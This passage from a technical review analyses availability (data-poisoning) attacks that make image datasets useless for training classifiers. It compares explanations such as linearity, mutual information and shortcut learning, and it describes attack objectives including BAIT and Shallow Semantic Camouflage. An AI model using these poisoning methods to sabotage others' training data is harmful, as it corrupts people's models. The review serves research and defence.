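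It is more doubtful that the drop in accuracy measures linearity, because AR noise causes the second-largest drop at a step of 1/255 even though a linear model can't separate it. The effect of AR noise shrinks at larger steps mainly because there is little accuracy left to lose. At 4/255, accuracy is down to 13.91% for the network trained with AR noise and 19.33% for its control.

Part of the problem is that "linear" has two meanings here. A function can be nearly linear close to each image without being one linear function for all images. Every ReLU network is linear within small regions, including the hand-built one that detects AR noise. The gradient attack tests only the area around one image, so it can't show whether the whole network has become simple.

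It also does not separate linearity from steepness. A linear function with a gentle slope would withstand the attack, because the loss rises in proportion to the slope. Liu and colleagues' other measurements also concern steepness. They calculated how strongly a network's outputs respond to small changes of a clean image in different directions. After training on PIL images, the response rose from 69.03 to 72.76 in the most sensitive direction and from 0.334 to 0.799 in the least sensitive, which they describe as greater sensitivity.

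The shortcut account also predicts greater sensitivity. A network that uses noise of 8/255 to identify the class has to respond strongly to changes of that size, and an attacker who follows the gradient can exploit that response. AR noise fits this explanation, since a network can be very sensitive to a pattern that no linear model can detect. A more direct test of linearity would be to fit a linear model to the poisoned network's scores on clean images and measure how closely it reproduces those scores.

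The half-poisoned networks raise another difficulty, because they still classify clean images well. The one trained with PIL on half of the data labelled 89.73% of clean images correctly, slightly more than its control at 87.69%, yet the smallest attack lowered its accuracy by 44.4 points, compared with 28.0 for the control. If its vulnerability meant that it had become too linear to learn complex features, its clean accuracy should have been lower.

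Low capacity also can't explain how far accuracy falls when all the data is perturbed. Liu and colleagues note that a linear classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 gets around 40%, while a ResNet-18 trained on PIL images gets 12.77%. Reducing the network to a linear model would account for a fall to about 40%. To fall further, the network must have learned the wrong thing, and a shortcut is the natural explanation. The increased vulnerability is then more likely a result of the shortcut than the cause of the damage.

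### Shared information between clean and perturbed images

Zhu, Miao and colleagues look at the network's features instead of its slopes. Let $Z = g(X)$ be the features that a poisoned network computes for a clean image, and $Z' = g(X')$ the features for its perturbed copy. Their mutual information is

$$I(Z, Z') = \int p(z,z') \log \frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')} \, dz\, dz'$$

where $p(z,z')$ is how likely the two sets of features are to occur together, and $p(z)$ and $p(z')$ are how likely each is by itself. If $Z$ and $Z'$ are unrelated, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and they share no information. The more one reveals about the other, the higher the value. Zhu, Miao and colleagues propose that an attack works by lowering it.

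Mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions. The researchers project both sets of features onto 2,000 random pairs of directions, estimate the mutual information of the resulting single numbers from histograms and average the results. A ResNet-18 trained on clean images scores 0.7122. They call the amount by which noise lowers this score the gap:

| Noise | Gap in mutual information | Accuracy lost (points) |
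|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0375 | 0.34 |
| Error-minimizing | 0.0722 | 70.28 |
| Neural tangent | 0.0996 | 71.34 |
| Error-maximizing | 0.1251 | 83.24 |
| Autoregressive | 0.1500 | 77.04 |
| Their own attack | 0.2153 | 84.50 |

Across all ten kinds of noise, the rank correlation between these two columns is the 0.78 mentioned earlier. Three other ways of estimating mutual information gave a similar trend. Unlike linear separability, this explanation fits AR noise, which has a large gap and does a lot of damage.

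However, the size of the gap only loosely matches the loss of accuracy. AR noise has the second largest gap but only the sixth largest loss of accuracy. Random noise, which is harmless, has half the gap of error-minimizing noise. Some of the gap probably reflects the mere presence of noise. In a linear classifier, where the features are the pixels, the gaps for four attacks lie between 0.0372 and 0.0378, almost exactly the value for random noise in the ResNet-18.

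The estimate also omits the part of the information that matters most for accuracy. Zhu, Miao and colleagues estimate mutual information within each class and average over the classes, on the assumption that this gives the total. It does not. A poisoned network's features for perturbed images determine the label $Y$ almost perfectly, and in that case the rules of probability give

$$I(Z, Z') = I(Z, Y) + I(Z, Z' \mid Y)$$

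They measure the last term, which is the average within classes. The averaging drops $I(Z,Y)$, which is how much information the features of a clean image contain about its class. The measured gap therefore indicates whether two dog images that look different to the network when clean still differ in the same way when perturbed, but it doesn't directly indicate whether a clean dog image still looks like a dog.

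### From the bound to an attack

Minimizing mutual information directly is impractical, so Zhu, Miao and colleagues derive an upper limit that is easier to lower. If the features of the perturbed images in each class follow roughly a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma_Y$, their proof gives

$$I(Z,Z') \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_Y \log\det\Sigma_Y + \tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e) - H(Z' \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}_Y\, C_Y\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

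(The published theorem has a plus sign before $H$, but the proof gives a minus sign.) The determinant $\det\Sigma_Y$ measures the spread of a class's features, and $d$ is the number of features. $H(Z' \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the perturbed features once the clean ones are known. The last term corrects for features that are not exactly normally distributed. So the more tightly the perturbed images of a class cluster, the less information their features can share with those of the clean images.

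This conclusion requires $H(Z' \mid Z)$ to stay the same, which the researchers assume but which need not be true. For example, if the network halves all its features for perturbed images, each class covers a much smaller region and $\det\Sigma_Y$ falls. But $H(Z' \mid Z)$ falls by exactly enough to cancel the change, because mutual information doesn't depend on scale. The bound therefore suggests a way to design an attack more than it explains why attacks work. A second theorem in the paper has a similar limitation. Under its assumptions, lower mutual information raises an upper limit on the error on clean images, but the error itself doesn't have to rise.

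The attack itself works very well. It alternates between training a surrogate on the perturbed images and adjusting the perturbations to lower, for each image $j$,

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{k:\, y_k \neq y_j} \exp(g_j \cdot g_k / \tau)}{\sum_{k:\, y_k = y_j} \exp(g_j \cdot g_k / \tau)}\right)$$

plus a small penalty on the distances between features. Here $g_j$ holds the features of perturbed image $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly similarity counts. The loss falls when images of the same class get more similar features and images of different classes get less similar ones.

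A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data scores 9.95% on CIFAR-10, 1.17% on CIFAR-100 and 1.03% on a hundred classes of ImageNet, which is about as good as guessing. With half the usual noise budget, CIFAR-10 accuracy is still only 10.49%. The attack also remains partly effective against adversarial training. When the victim trains with a budget of 8/255, accuracy is 70.56%, compared with 85.10% for clean data, while most other attacks lower it by less than three points. With a budget of 6/255, accuracy is 45.55%. However, the most effective defence tested raised accuracy to 86.18%. Generating the noise takes about 3.6 hours on a GPU.

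The success of this attack is weak evidence for the mutual-information account, because the shortcut account predicts it too. Noise that puts each class in a tight cluster far from the others makes the label very easy to predict. The bound concerns only the spread within a class, so it gives no reason to push different classes apart. Accuracy was 51.65% when the researchers kept only the distance penalty, the part of the loss closest to the covariance in the theorem, and 10.09% when they kept only the similarity term. They attribute the difference to normalization layers, which undo changes in scale.

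A better experiment adds a penalty on mutual information to existing attacks. For error-minimizing noise, the penalty raised the gap from 0.0722 to 0.1786 and lowered the victim's accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. For error-maximizing noise, the gap rose from 0.1251 to 0.1939, but accuracy fell only from 11.21% to 10.01% because it was already close to chance. The first result suggests that lowering mutual information can strengthen an attack, although the penalty may also have made the noise easier to learn.

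### The same gap with and without damage

If lower mutual information causes the damage, similar gaps should come with similar losses. Zhu, Miao and colleagues also measured the gap for victims who use defences, and these results contradict the prediction. The fourth column subtracts the gap for random noise under the same kind of training:

| Noise | Victim's training | Gap | Gap beyond random noise | Accuracy lost (points) |
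|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | Standard | 0.0722 | 0.0347 | 70.28 |
| Error-minimizing | Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.0731 | 0.0207 | 0.53 |
| Their own attack | Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.0915 | 0.0391 | 14.54 |
| Their own attack | Compressed images | 0.0732 | 0.0382 | 1.36 |

Error-minimizing noise produces almost the same gap in the first two rows, but it lowers accuracy by 70 points under standard training and by about half a point under adversarial training. Zhu, Miao and colleagues interpret the adversarial results differently because most attacks have a gap close to that of random noise under adversarial training. This correction is fair, and it reduces the gap for error-minimizing noise. But the account still fails, because with the same correction their own attack on compressed images has a larger gap than error-minimizing noise under standard training, yet lowers accuracy by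 only 1.36 points.

This is probably because mutual information counts all shared information equally. The gap may be the same whether a network loses background details it never needed or the shape of the dog. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes, so the information it loses may matter less for telling the classes apart. Within one kind of training, a larger gap still tends to go with more damage, as one would expect if networks that rely more on the noise encode clean and perturbed images more differently. Lower mutual information is therefore a plausible symptom of shortcut learning.

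A loss of information can't fully explain the effect of error-maximizing noise. The measurement covers the network's features but not its last layer, so a network could keep all the information about cats and dogs and still mislabel both. Networks trained on data with error-maximizing noise come close to this, since replacing only the last layer raises their accuracy from 8% to 70%. Losing information could explain why a network does no better than guessing, but a network must keep some information to do worse than guessing.

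## What do these attacks show about simplicity bias?

The shortcut account depends on simplicity bias to explain why a network relies on faint noise when the photograph also predicts the label. Most research on simplicity bias uses features that people can easily see, such as digits, colours and backgrounds. The attacks use faint noise instead, so they also test researchers' ideas about what makes a feature simple.

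### Networks that ignore half of an image

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made each training image by stacking two pictures, so that one half is a handwritten digit from MNIST and the other is a photo from CIFAR-10. Images in the first class combine a zero with a car, and those in the second combine a one with a truck. A network trained only on the photos can tell the classes apart with 95.4% accuracy.

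Shah and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on the stacked images, then replaced one half of each image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. The networks did no better than chance when the digits were randomized. Randomizing the photos changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence, so they classified a one with a car the same way as a one with a truck.

The researchers define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs if it uses only that feature. If one class has positive values and the other negative values, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five slabs along a line, it needs four. Fully connected networks given one feature of the first kind and 249 of the second relied only on the simple one, even though they could learn the slabs well when the simple feature was missing.

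The preference persisted even when it reduced accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature could predict only 95% of labels, while each of the seven-slab features could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. They fitted at least 98% of the training data, so they apparently memorized many of the exceptions instead of learning the slabs.

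A theorem covers a network with one hidden layer and $d$ inputs. One input is a simple feature, one is a three-slab feature and the rest are noise. After a constant number of training steps, the weights on the simple feature are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab feature, which have barely changed since initialization.

These datasets are unusually tidy. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the evidence for extreme simplicity bias comes from semi-synthetic data because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature. The test with random halves also measures only the network's output, so a network could still encode something about the cars and trucks in its earlier layers, as some poisoned networks do with their training photos.

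### What an untrained network already encodes

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of coloured, textured shapes and trained linear classifiers to predict colour, shape or texture from a network's upper layers. In networks with random weights, colour was the easiest to predict, followed by shape and then texture.

They then trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order. The less favoured feature sometimes became harder to read than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In some cases, an easy feature that predicted the label less reliably suppressed a harder, more reliable one.

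The order is not universal, since networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely more on texture than on shape. It is more useful that an untrained network can indicate which features the trained one will rely on, because this allows a test of availability attacks that requires no poisoned network. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues have already done half of this test. In their control with random weights, a linear layer on an untrained ResNet-18 classified about 36% of clean photos correctly. The other half would be to fit the same kind of layer to photos of one class, each carrying the noise of a random class, and measure how well it identifies the noise. AR noise would be the most interesting case, because a linear model can't separate it from raw pixel values, but random filters followed by a ReLU might already respond differently to different rules.

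### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons why a network might use a feature: predictivity, which is how often the feature gives the right label, and availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. A feature is more available if it is larger or repeated, and less available if the network has to undo several nonlinear steps to recover it.

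In one study, researchers generated data with two features and compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When both features were 90% predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured the more available feature even though it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones.

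The same happened with pictures. A ResNet-18 learned to classify images containing a circle and a square, whose colours both predicted the label. It relied more on the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network favoured the circle even if its colour predicted the label less reliably.

### A model with two features

A small model shows how a difference in size can produce such a preference. Suppose every training example has the label $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ and consists of two numbers, $ya$ and $yb$. Both features predict the label perfectly and differ only in size. A logistic model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ has the margin

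$$m = a w_1 + b w_2$$

and the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_1 = \frac{\eta a}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \Delta w_2 = \frac{\eta b}{1+e^{m}}$$

If both weights start at zero, they always stay in the ratio $a : b$. The margin multiplies each weight by its feature's size again, so the two features contribute to it in the ratio $a^2 : b^2$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the first feature contributes $1/1.09$, or about 92%, of the margin.

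The shared denominator slows the learning of the second feature. At the start $m = 0$, so the factor $1/(1+e^m)$ is 0.5. When the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the factor is 0.01, and both weights grow fifty times more slowly. For very small steps, the margin after training time $t$ satisfies

$$m + e^{m} - 1 = (a^2+b^2)\,t$$

The model reaches a probability of 99% at $t \approx 94$, when the margin is $m \approx 4.6$. The second feature contributes only 0.38 to this margin, enough for a probability of 59% by itself. If the first feature had been missing from the training data, the second would have reached a margin of about 2.0 by then, for a probability of 88%. Hermann and colleagues cite a theory of this kind of effect by Pezeshki and colleagues (2021), who call it gradient starvation.

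The model explains how noise can be the larger feature, because only the part that points the same way in every image of a class counts towards a feature's size. If a photo's colour values are typically around 0.5, its $\ell_2$ norm is about 28, sixteen times that of noise at the usual limit of 8/255. But most of what makes up the photo's norm differs from one dog photo to the next, while class-wise noise is the same in all of them.

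The model's main limitation is that it doesn't predict that the attack works. A clean image corresponds to an example without the first feature, and the model still classifies it correctly because $b w_2$ is small but has the right sign. The model also omits the variation in image content within each class of real photographs, where a weak signal can easily be lost. Finally, the second weight never shrinks, so the model can't describe a network that loses image features it has learned or assigns them to the wrong class.

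The model also has no hidden layers, and adding them can make the preference much stronger. Suppose each weight is the square of another, $w_i = u_i^2$, as in a simple two-layer network whose layers share their weights. Larger weights then grow faster, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ grow exponentially at rates proportional to $a$ and $b$. If both start at 0.01, the first feature supplies 99.6% of the margin by the time the model reaches 99%, instead of 92%. This fits the finding that depth increases the bias, and it comes close to the result with the stacked images, where networks ignored the photos entirely.

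### Are linear models biased too?

The two-feature model is linear, but its result doesn't conflict with Hermann and colleagues' proof that linear networks are unbiased towards available features, because the two results use different measures.

The theorem is about very wide two-layer networks. It uses a measure of how much the learned function changes when one feature is rescaled, ignoring the function's overall size. In the linear case the function has only one component, so rescaling a feature changes only the function's size, and the measure is zero whatever the features are. But the function still weights two equally predictive features in the ratio $a^2 : b^2$, as in the logistic model.

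The researchers prove that ReLU networks are biased toward the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, where $a_i$ is the feature's availability and $\mu_i$ increases with its predictivity. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the researchers' measure, so the theorem establishes the direction of the bias much better than its strength.

In their experiments, linear models were relatively unbiased. The features were noisy, so the squared-error loss had a single best solution that doesn't depend on the features' scale. Given enough time, a linear model can make up for a small feature with a large weight. A poisoned network, however, can fit its training data almost perfectly in many ways, and which solution it reaches depends on what it learns first. The logistic model is closer to this case than the squared-error model is.

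### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* extends the idea to networks that have no obvious list of features. The neural tangent kernel $k(x,s)$ is the dot product of two gradients, which describe how the network's output for the images $x$ and $s$ depends on its weights. A large value means that a training step on one image also changes the output for the other. An eigenfunction $\phi$ of the kernel gives each image a number such that

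$$\lambda\,\phi(x) = \int k(x,s)\,\phi(s)\,d\rho(s)$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the data. Applying the kernel to $\phi$ only multiplies it by the eigenvalue $\lambda$, and networks learn eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first. The paper treats these eigenfunctions as the network's features.

The paper proves that, for a linear network trained on clustered data, directions belonging to large clusters have large eigenvalues. If 95% of waterbirds in the training photos are in front of water, the combination of waterbird and water forms a large cluster, and the network learns its direction early. Large clusters also keep more influence at the end of training, but only if the images within them vary.

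The paper scores any labelling $g$ of the images by its availability:

$$A(K,g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of images, and $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a dataset of digits with a patch in the corner, the patch's score rose as the patch grew from one pixel to 7 by 7 pixels. For photos of birds and of faces, the shortcut labels had higher scores than the true labels.

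The results for photos are not fully independent, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at what trained networks predicted. The difference was also small. On the bird photos, about 83% of the network's test predictions matched the shortcut label and about 82% matched the true one.

The availability measure failed to identify a shortcut in one experiment, in which the researchers shrank the birds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. The network's final predictions were closer to the background than to the bird, so the background was a shortcut, but its availability was consistently lower than the true label's. The network had begun by classifying every bird as a landbird, the more common class. This first shortcut raised the availability of any labelling that resembled it, which masked the background shortcut.

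CIFAR-10's classes are equally large, so this failure is less likely there, but comparing noise with photographs raises another problem. In the two-feature model, the kernel is $a^2 y y^\top$ for the first feature alone and $b^2 y y^\top$ for the second alone. Dividing by $\lVert K\rVert_F$ cancels $a^2$ and $b^2$, so each feature scores exactly 1. Testing whether noise alone is more available than photographs alone would require leaving out that division.

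### What the attacks add

In the experiments with digits, circles and backgrounds, networks prefer a feature that a person would notice immediately. The attacks show that visibility to people is a poor guide to how available a feature is to a network. Class-wise noise is nearly invisible, but it is highly available because it covers the whole image.

The attacks also show that a feature's availability depends on more than the area it covers. One-Pixel Shortcut changes a single pixel and class-wise noise changes all 1,024, but the change to the single pixel is strong enough to compensate for its small area. Hermann and colleagues' broader definition, which counts both size and repetition, accounts for these two attacks better than area alone does.

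AR noise is harder to fit into these definitions. It averages out to zero in every class, so its size in the two-feature model would be $a = 0$. By Shah's definition, it resembles a slab feature, which a single straight cut can't separate. Yet a ResNet-18 learns to rely on it more than on the photograph. Simplicity depends on the architecture, and counting the straight pieces of a boundary in pixel space doesn't account for what a convolutional filter can do.

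Another difference is that adversarial training protects a victim model against most availability attacks, but Shah and colleagues found that it didn't remove simplicity bias on their datasets. This is probably because a small perturbation can cancel equally small noise but can't turn a handwritten zero into a one.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits, with colour as the shortcut. The networks learned the colour first, and the digit became dominant only later. Networks trained on poisoned data often do the reverse, learning about the images first and relying on the noise later. Predictivity may explain the difference. Colour in such datasets usually predicts the wrong label for some training images, and these errors keep pushing the network towards the digit. An attacker can remove this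 limit on the shortcut by adding noise that predicts the right label for every training image.

Li and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the inputs strengthened the preference for colour, while training on smaller batches weakened it. The strength of the preference for the same network and shortcut therefore depends partly on how the victim trains.

### Starting from a pretrained network

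The network's starting weights matter too. In the eigenfunction paper, a ResNet-18 was trained to tell cats from dogs on photos where nearly all the cats were dark and nearly all the dogs were light. Starting from random weights, it relied on colour. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, it relied more on the animal. The true label also had the higher availability score in that case.

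*When Priors Backfire* tests this with availability attacks. The researchers took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained all their layers further on perturbed images. These are clean test accuracies for a ResNet-18:

| Training data | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, pretrained | SVHN, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | | 84.10% | 55.73% | 90.96% |
| Error-minimizing | 16.42% | 61.82% | 55.53% | 37.55% |
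| Robust error-minimizing | 15.18% | 74.46% | 55.22% | 76.45% |
| Transferable (Ren) | 10.67% | 82.72% | 55.20% | 41.15% |
| LSP | 13.54% | 54.20% | 36.98% | 38.91% |
| Game-theoretic | 13.25% | 23.17% | 54.09% | 39.68% |

(The game-theoretic attack models attacker and victim as two players and uses a generator network to produce the noise.)

On CIFAR-10, pretraining removes nearly all the harm from Ren's noise and much of the harm from most of the others. The game-theoretic noise is the exception and still limits the pretrained ResNet-18 to 23.17% accuracy. But a pretrained ResNet-50 reaches 71.42% on the same kind of noise, so this exception depends on the network.

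The first column may come from different experiments than the rest, since its figures for error-minimizing noise and LSP match Huang's class-wise result and Yu's result to two decimal places. The pretrained networks reach only 84.10% on clean CIFAR-10, about ten points less than a ResNet-18 normally reaches when trained from scratch. The size of the recovery is therefore approximate, but these differences are far too small to explain a rise from 11% to 83%.

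Pretraining helps most when the network has learned something relevant from it. The house numbers in SVHN look little like ImageNet photos, and every attack in the table except robust error-minimizing noise still holds accuracy on SVHN to about 40%. The reverse experiment, in which the researchers pretrained networks on either CIFAR-100 or SVHN before training them on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, also supports this. With Ren's noise, accuracy was 82.26% after pretraining on CIFAR-100 and 49.00% after SVHN. With LSP, it was 60.64% and 38.53%.

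The two-feature model can explain this. Useful pretraining makes the image content a larger feature, so $b$ may exceed $a$. The network then quickly learns to classify the photos, and the shrinking loss slows the learning of the noise instead. Consistent with this, a pretrained network's weights moved about as far during training on images with error-minimizing noise as on clean images, and its training and test accuracy rose together. Test accuracy fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones.

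However, good starting weights didn't protect the network that Wu and colleagues trained further on one-pixel images. The difference may come from the type of noise or from the learning rate. *When Priors Backfire* uses a low rate of 0.001, which keeps a network closer to its starting weights. Repeating the experiment at several learning rates would show how much of the protection comes from the pretrained features and how much from the low rate.

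### Frozen early layers as a filter

A victim can also stop some pretrained layers from changing at all. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* froze different layer groups of a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained the others on perturbed CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-18 has four such groups:

| Training data | From scratch | First group frozen | First two frozen | Last two frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
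| Clean | 93.40% | 95.21% | 90.54% | 93.42% |
| Error-minimizing | 18.47% | 55.48% | 64.93% | 43.15% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 17.25% | 29.38% | 45.76% | 24.83% |
| Neural tangent | 11.83% | 29.34% | 67.12% | 14.57% |
| Autoregressive | 13.91% | 33.61% | 79.27% | 12.41% |

Freezing the first two groups helps more than freezing the last two for every kind of noise, and the difference is largest for AR noise. This makes sense if a network detects AR noise with small filters in its early layers. Freezing those layers stops the network from learning the filters, but freezing later layers doesn't. The figure for AR noise is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 64.05% for what seems to be the same set-up.

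The researchers say frequency explains why the frozen layers resist noise. Photographs have most of their energy in gradual changes across the image, and pretrained filters respond mainly to those, while the perturbations are relatively stronger in fine detail.

This explanation can't cover every attack. LSP noise is made of coarse squares, which such a filter should mostly let through. LSP did keep more of its strength than error-minimizing noise did on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network above, though that network had no frozen layers.

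The filtering account also predicts that better early layers should block more noise. To test this, the researchers added small classifiers to the early layers during pretraining, which forces those layers to carry more information about the class. They then varied the weight given to these classifiers. As it rose from 1 to 7, accuracy rose from 66.47% to 80.57% with error-minimizing noise and from 63.88% to 73.12% with AR noise. This graded response supports the account better than the comparison of frozen groups alone, because every network in this test had its early layers frozen.

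### Attacks designed for pretrained networks

Using a pretrained surrogate does little to solve this problem with existing methods. In *When Priors Backfire*, switching to a pretrained surrogate to make error-minimizing noise lowered a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy only from 61.82% to 59.84%. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, noise computed for particular pretrained weights could hold accuracy to 28% on a network with the same weights, but accuracy rose to 45% or more on networks with other weights.

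Each paper therefore proposes a new attack. The one in *When Priors Backfire* is BAIT, short for "Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets". It trains a pretrained surrogate on perturbed images with their correct labels. It then puts the noise of class $j$ on an image $x^i$ from a different class $i$ and adjusts the noise to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)$$

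so that the surrogate predicts $j$. This turns the test with moved noise into a training objective, because the noise has to win when it and the photo disagree. The attacker starts with the wrong class that the surrogate finds most plausible, moves on to random classes and finishes with the least plausible one.

BAIT lowers the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40% on CIFAR-10, 20.77% on CIFAR-100 and 14.37% on SVHN. A pretrained network can therefore still learn to rely on the noise rather than the original image, if the noise is a strong enough feature. JPEG compression has little effect until the lowest quality setting, where accuracy rises to 68.08%. But BAIT noise is class-wise, and orthogonal projection removes most of the harm from other class-wise noise, so projection would be a harder test than compression.

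The attack in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, tries to get past the early layers unnoticed. It adds a penalty to the surrogate's training,

$$\big\lVert \mathrm{Gram}(g(x+\delta)) - \mathrm{Gram}(g_{\mathrm{ref}}(x))\big\rVert_F^2$$

where $g$ gives the surrogate's early features and $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ those of a frozen reference network. A Gram matrix records which feature channels tend to be active together, a rough summary of texture. The penalty keeps the early features of a perturbed image statistically close to those of a natural one, so the noise has to do its work in the deeper layers.

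This attack lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 32.96% when the victim's early layers are frozen at their ImageNet weights, while the strongest of seven older attacks lowers it only to 46.88%. When the early layers come from the modified pretraining, accuracy rises to between 44.95% and 55.29%, depending on the weight given to the extra classifiers. The attack lowers the accuracy of a network trained from scratch much further, to 12.34%.

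## Why does the effect fade when part of the data is clean?

A shortcut lowers the loss only on images that carry it. If some training images are clean, a network that has learned only the noise still misclassifies them, so training continues to teach it what dogs and trucks look like. In the two-feature model, the clean images keep the image feature growing after the network has fitted the perturbed images using the noise. The shortcut account therefore predicts that the network will learn both features and use image content to classify clean test images. The perturbed images should add little, so accuracy should be close to that from training on the clean images alone.

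Yu and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned images with one trained on only the clean images. With LSP noise on 80% of CIFAR-10, the first network reached 86.3% accuracy and the second 86.5%. When half of the images or fewer had noise, the two networks were within half a percentage point of each other for all three attacks tested. LSP noise on every image lowers accuracy to 13.5%, so leaving a fifth of the images clean recovers nearly all of the loss.

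In this case, the attack fails if the goal was to ruin the victim's network, but succeeds if the goal was to make the photos worthless as training data, because the victim would have done as well without them. Liu and colleagues prefer the second standard. They used PIL, their attack made with a linear model, to estimate how many clean images the perturbed ones are worth. Adding 45,000 perturbed images to 5,000 clean ones raised accuracy from 68.78% to 74.81%, while adding another 5,000 clean images instead raised it to 80.04%. Linear interpolation between the accuracies in their tables gives a closer estimate, that the 45,000 perturbed images are worth about 2,700 clean ones.

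### Do the perturbed images help or harm?

Three studies trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% clean and 90% perturbed images:

| Training data | Yu | Sandoval-Segura | Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tenth alone | 82.6% | 81.01% | 68.78% to 77.96% |
| With LSP | 85.7% | | 74.30% |
| With error-minimizing noise | 85.2% | 78.76% | 70.37% |
| With error-maximizing noise | 85.3% | 81.63% | 80.40% |
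| With autoregressive noise | | 76.13% | 79.55% |

(Liu's error-maximizing noise is the targeted version.)

In Yu's experiments the perturbed images raise accuracy by about three points, so they are slightly useful. AR noise lowers accuracy by 4.9 points in the experiments of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues but raises it by 1.6 points in Liu's.

The baselines explain much of this conflict. Liu and colleagues trained seven networks on a clean tenth of the data, repeating the images to keep the dataset the same size. Six of them scored between 68.78% and 71.12%, and the seventh, which they used as the baseline for AR noise, scored 77.96%. If the baseline were the average of the other six, AR noise would add 9.5 points. The scores for the two AR mixtures differ by only 3.4 points, so the laboratories' results agree more closely for the mixture than for the clean images alone.

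Error-maximizing noise seems to leave the images most useful. With 20% clean data, Yu's network gained 1.7 points from images with this noise, more than from those with either of the other attacks. In Sandoval-Segura's experiments, it is the only noise that did not lower accuracy when the clean share was 10% or 5%. Their table attaches the wrong citations to the two optimized attacks, so the rows could be swapped, but the other two studies support the same conclusion. This fits the earlier finding that networks trained on this noise still learn useful features but attach them to the wrong labels, which a few clean images may be enough to correct.

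### One gradient step

Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem about why clean images keep their value. Let $\alpha$ be the perturbed share of the data, $L_u$ the average loss on the perturbed images and $L_c$ the average loss on the clean ones. Training lowers $\alpha L_u + (1-\alpha)L_c$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the clean loss by about

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\left[\alpha\, \nabla L_c \cdot \nabla L_u + (1-\alpha)\lVert \nabla L_c\rVert^2\right]$$

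The theorem assumes that the two gradients are orthogonal throughout training. Their dot product is then zero, which leaves

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta(1-\alpha)\lVert \nabla L_c\rVert^2$$

This is equivalent to training on the clean images alone with a learning rate $1-\alpha$ times as large. With 90% of the data perturbed, each step makes a tenth as much progress on the clean images. But a pass through the mixture takes ten times as many steps as a pass through its clean part, so the progress per pass is about the same.

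The conclusion depends on the assumption, which Liu and colleagues checked by comparing weight updates from clean images and their perturbed copies, as described earlier for AR noise and LSP. They measured cosine similarity, which is 0 for orthogonal gradients. Before training, it was between 0.62 and 0.73 across the eight attacks. During the first epoch it was above 0.99 for five of the attacks, and by the tenth it was within 0.1 of zero for all eight.

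So the assumption is false early in training, when the two gradients mostly agree. During this period, perturbed images help the victim's network learn the clean ones, which may explain the small gains in the table.

The later cosines seem to support the theorem better, but they come from networks that had seen no clean images and classified them poorly. A network trained on a mixture classifies clean images well, and its gradients could behave differently. The cosine also doesn't measure the length of the gradients. Once a network labels nearly every perturbed image correctly, $\nabla L_u$ is short, and its direction hardly matters. Suppose 90% of the data is perturbed, the cosine is 0.5 and $\nabla L_u$ is a hundredth as long as $\nabla L_c$. The first term in the brackets is then $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.0045$ in units of $\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2$, against 0.1 for the second. The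 shortcut account therefore doesn't depend on orthogonal gradients, because perturbed images become nearly neutral once the network has fitted them.

### When perturbed data makes things worse

The same formula gives the condition for harm. A step raises the clean loss if

$$\cos(\nabla L_c, \nabla L_u)\,\frac{\lVert\nabla L_u\rVert}{\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert} < -\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With half of the data clean, the right-hand side is $-1$, so the perturbed gradient would have to point against the clean one and be at least as long. With 5% clean data, the right-hand side is $-1/19$, so a slight conflict between the two gradients is enough.

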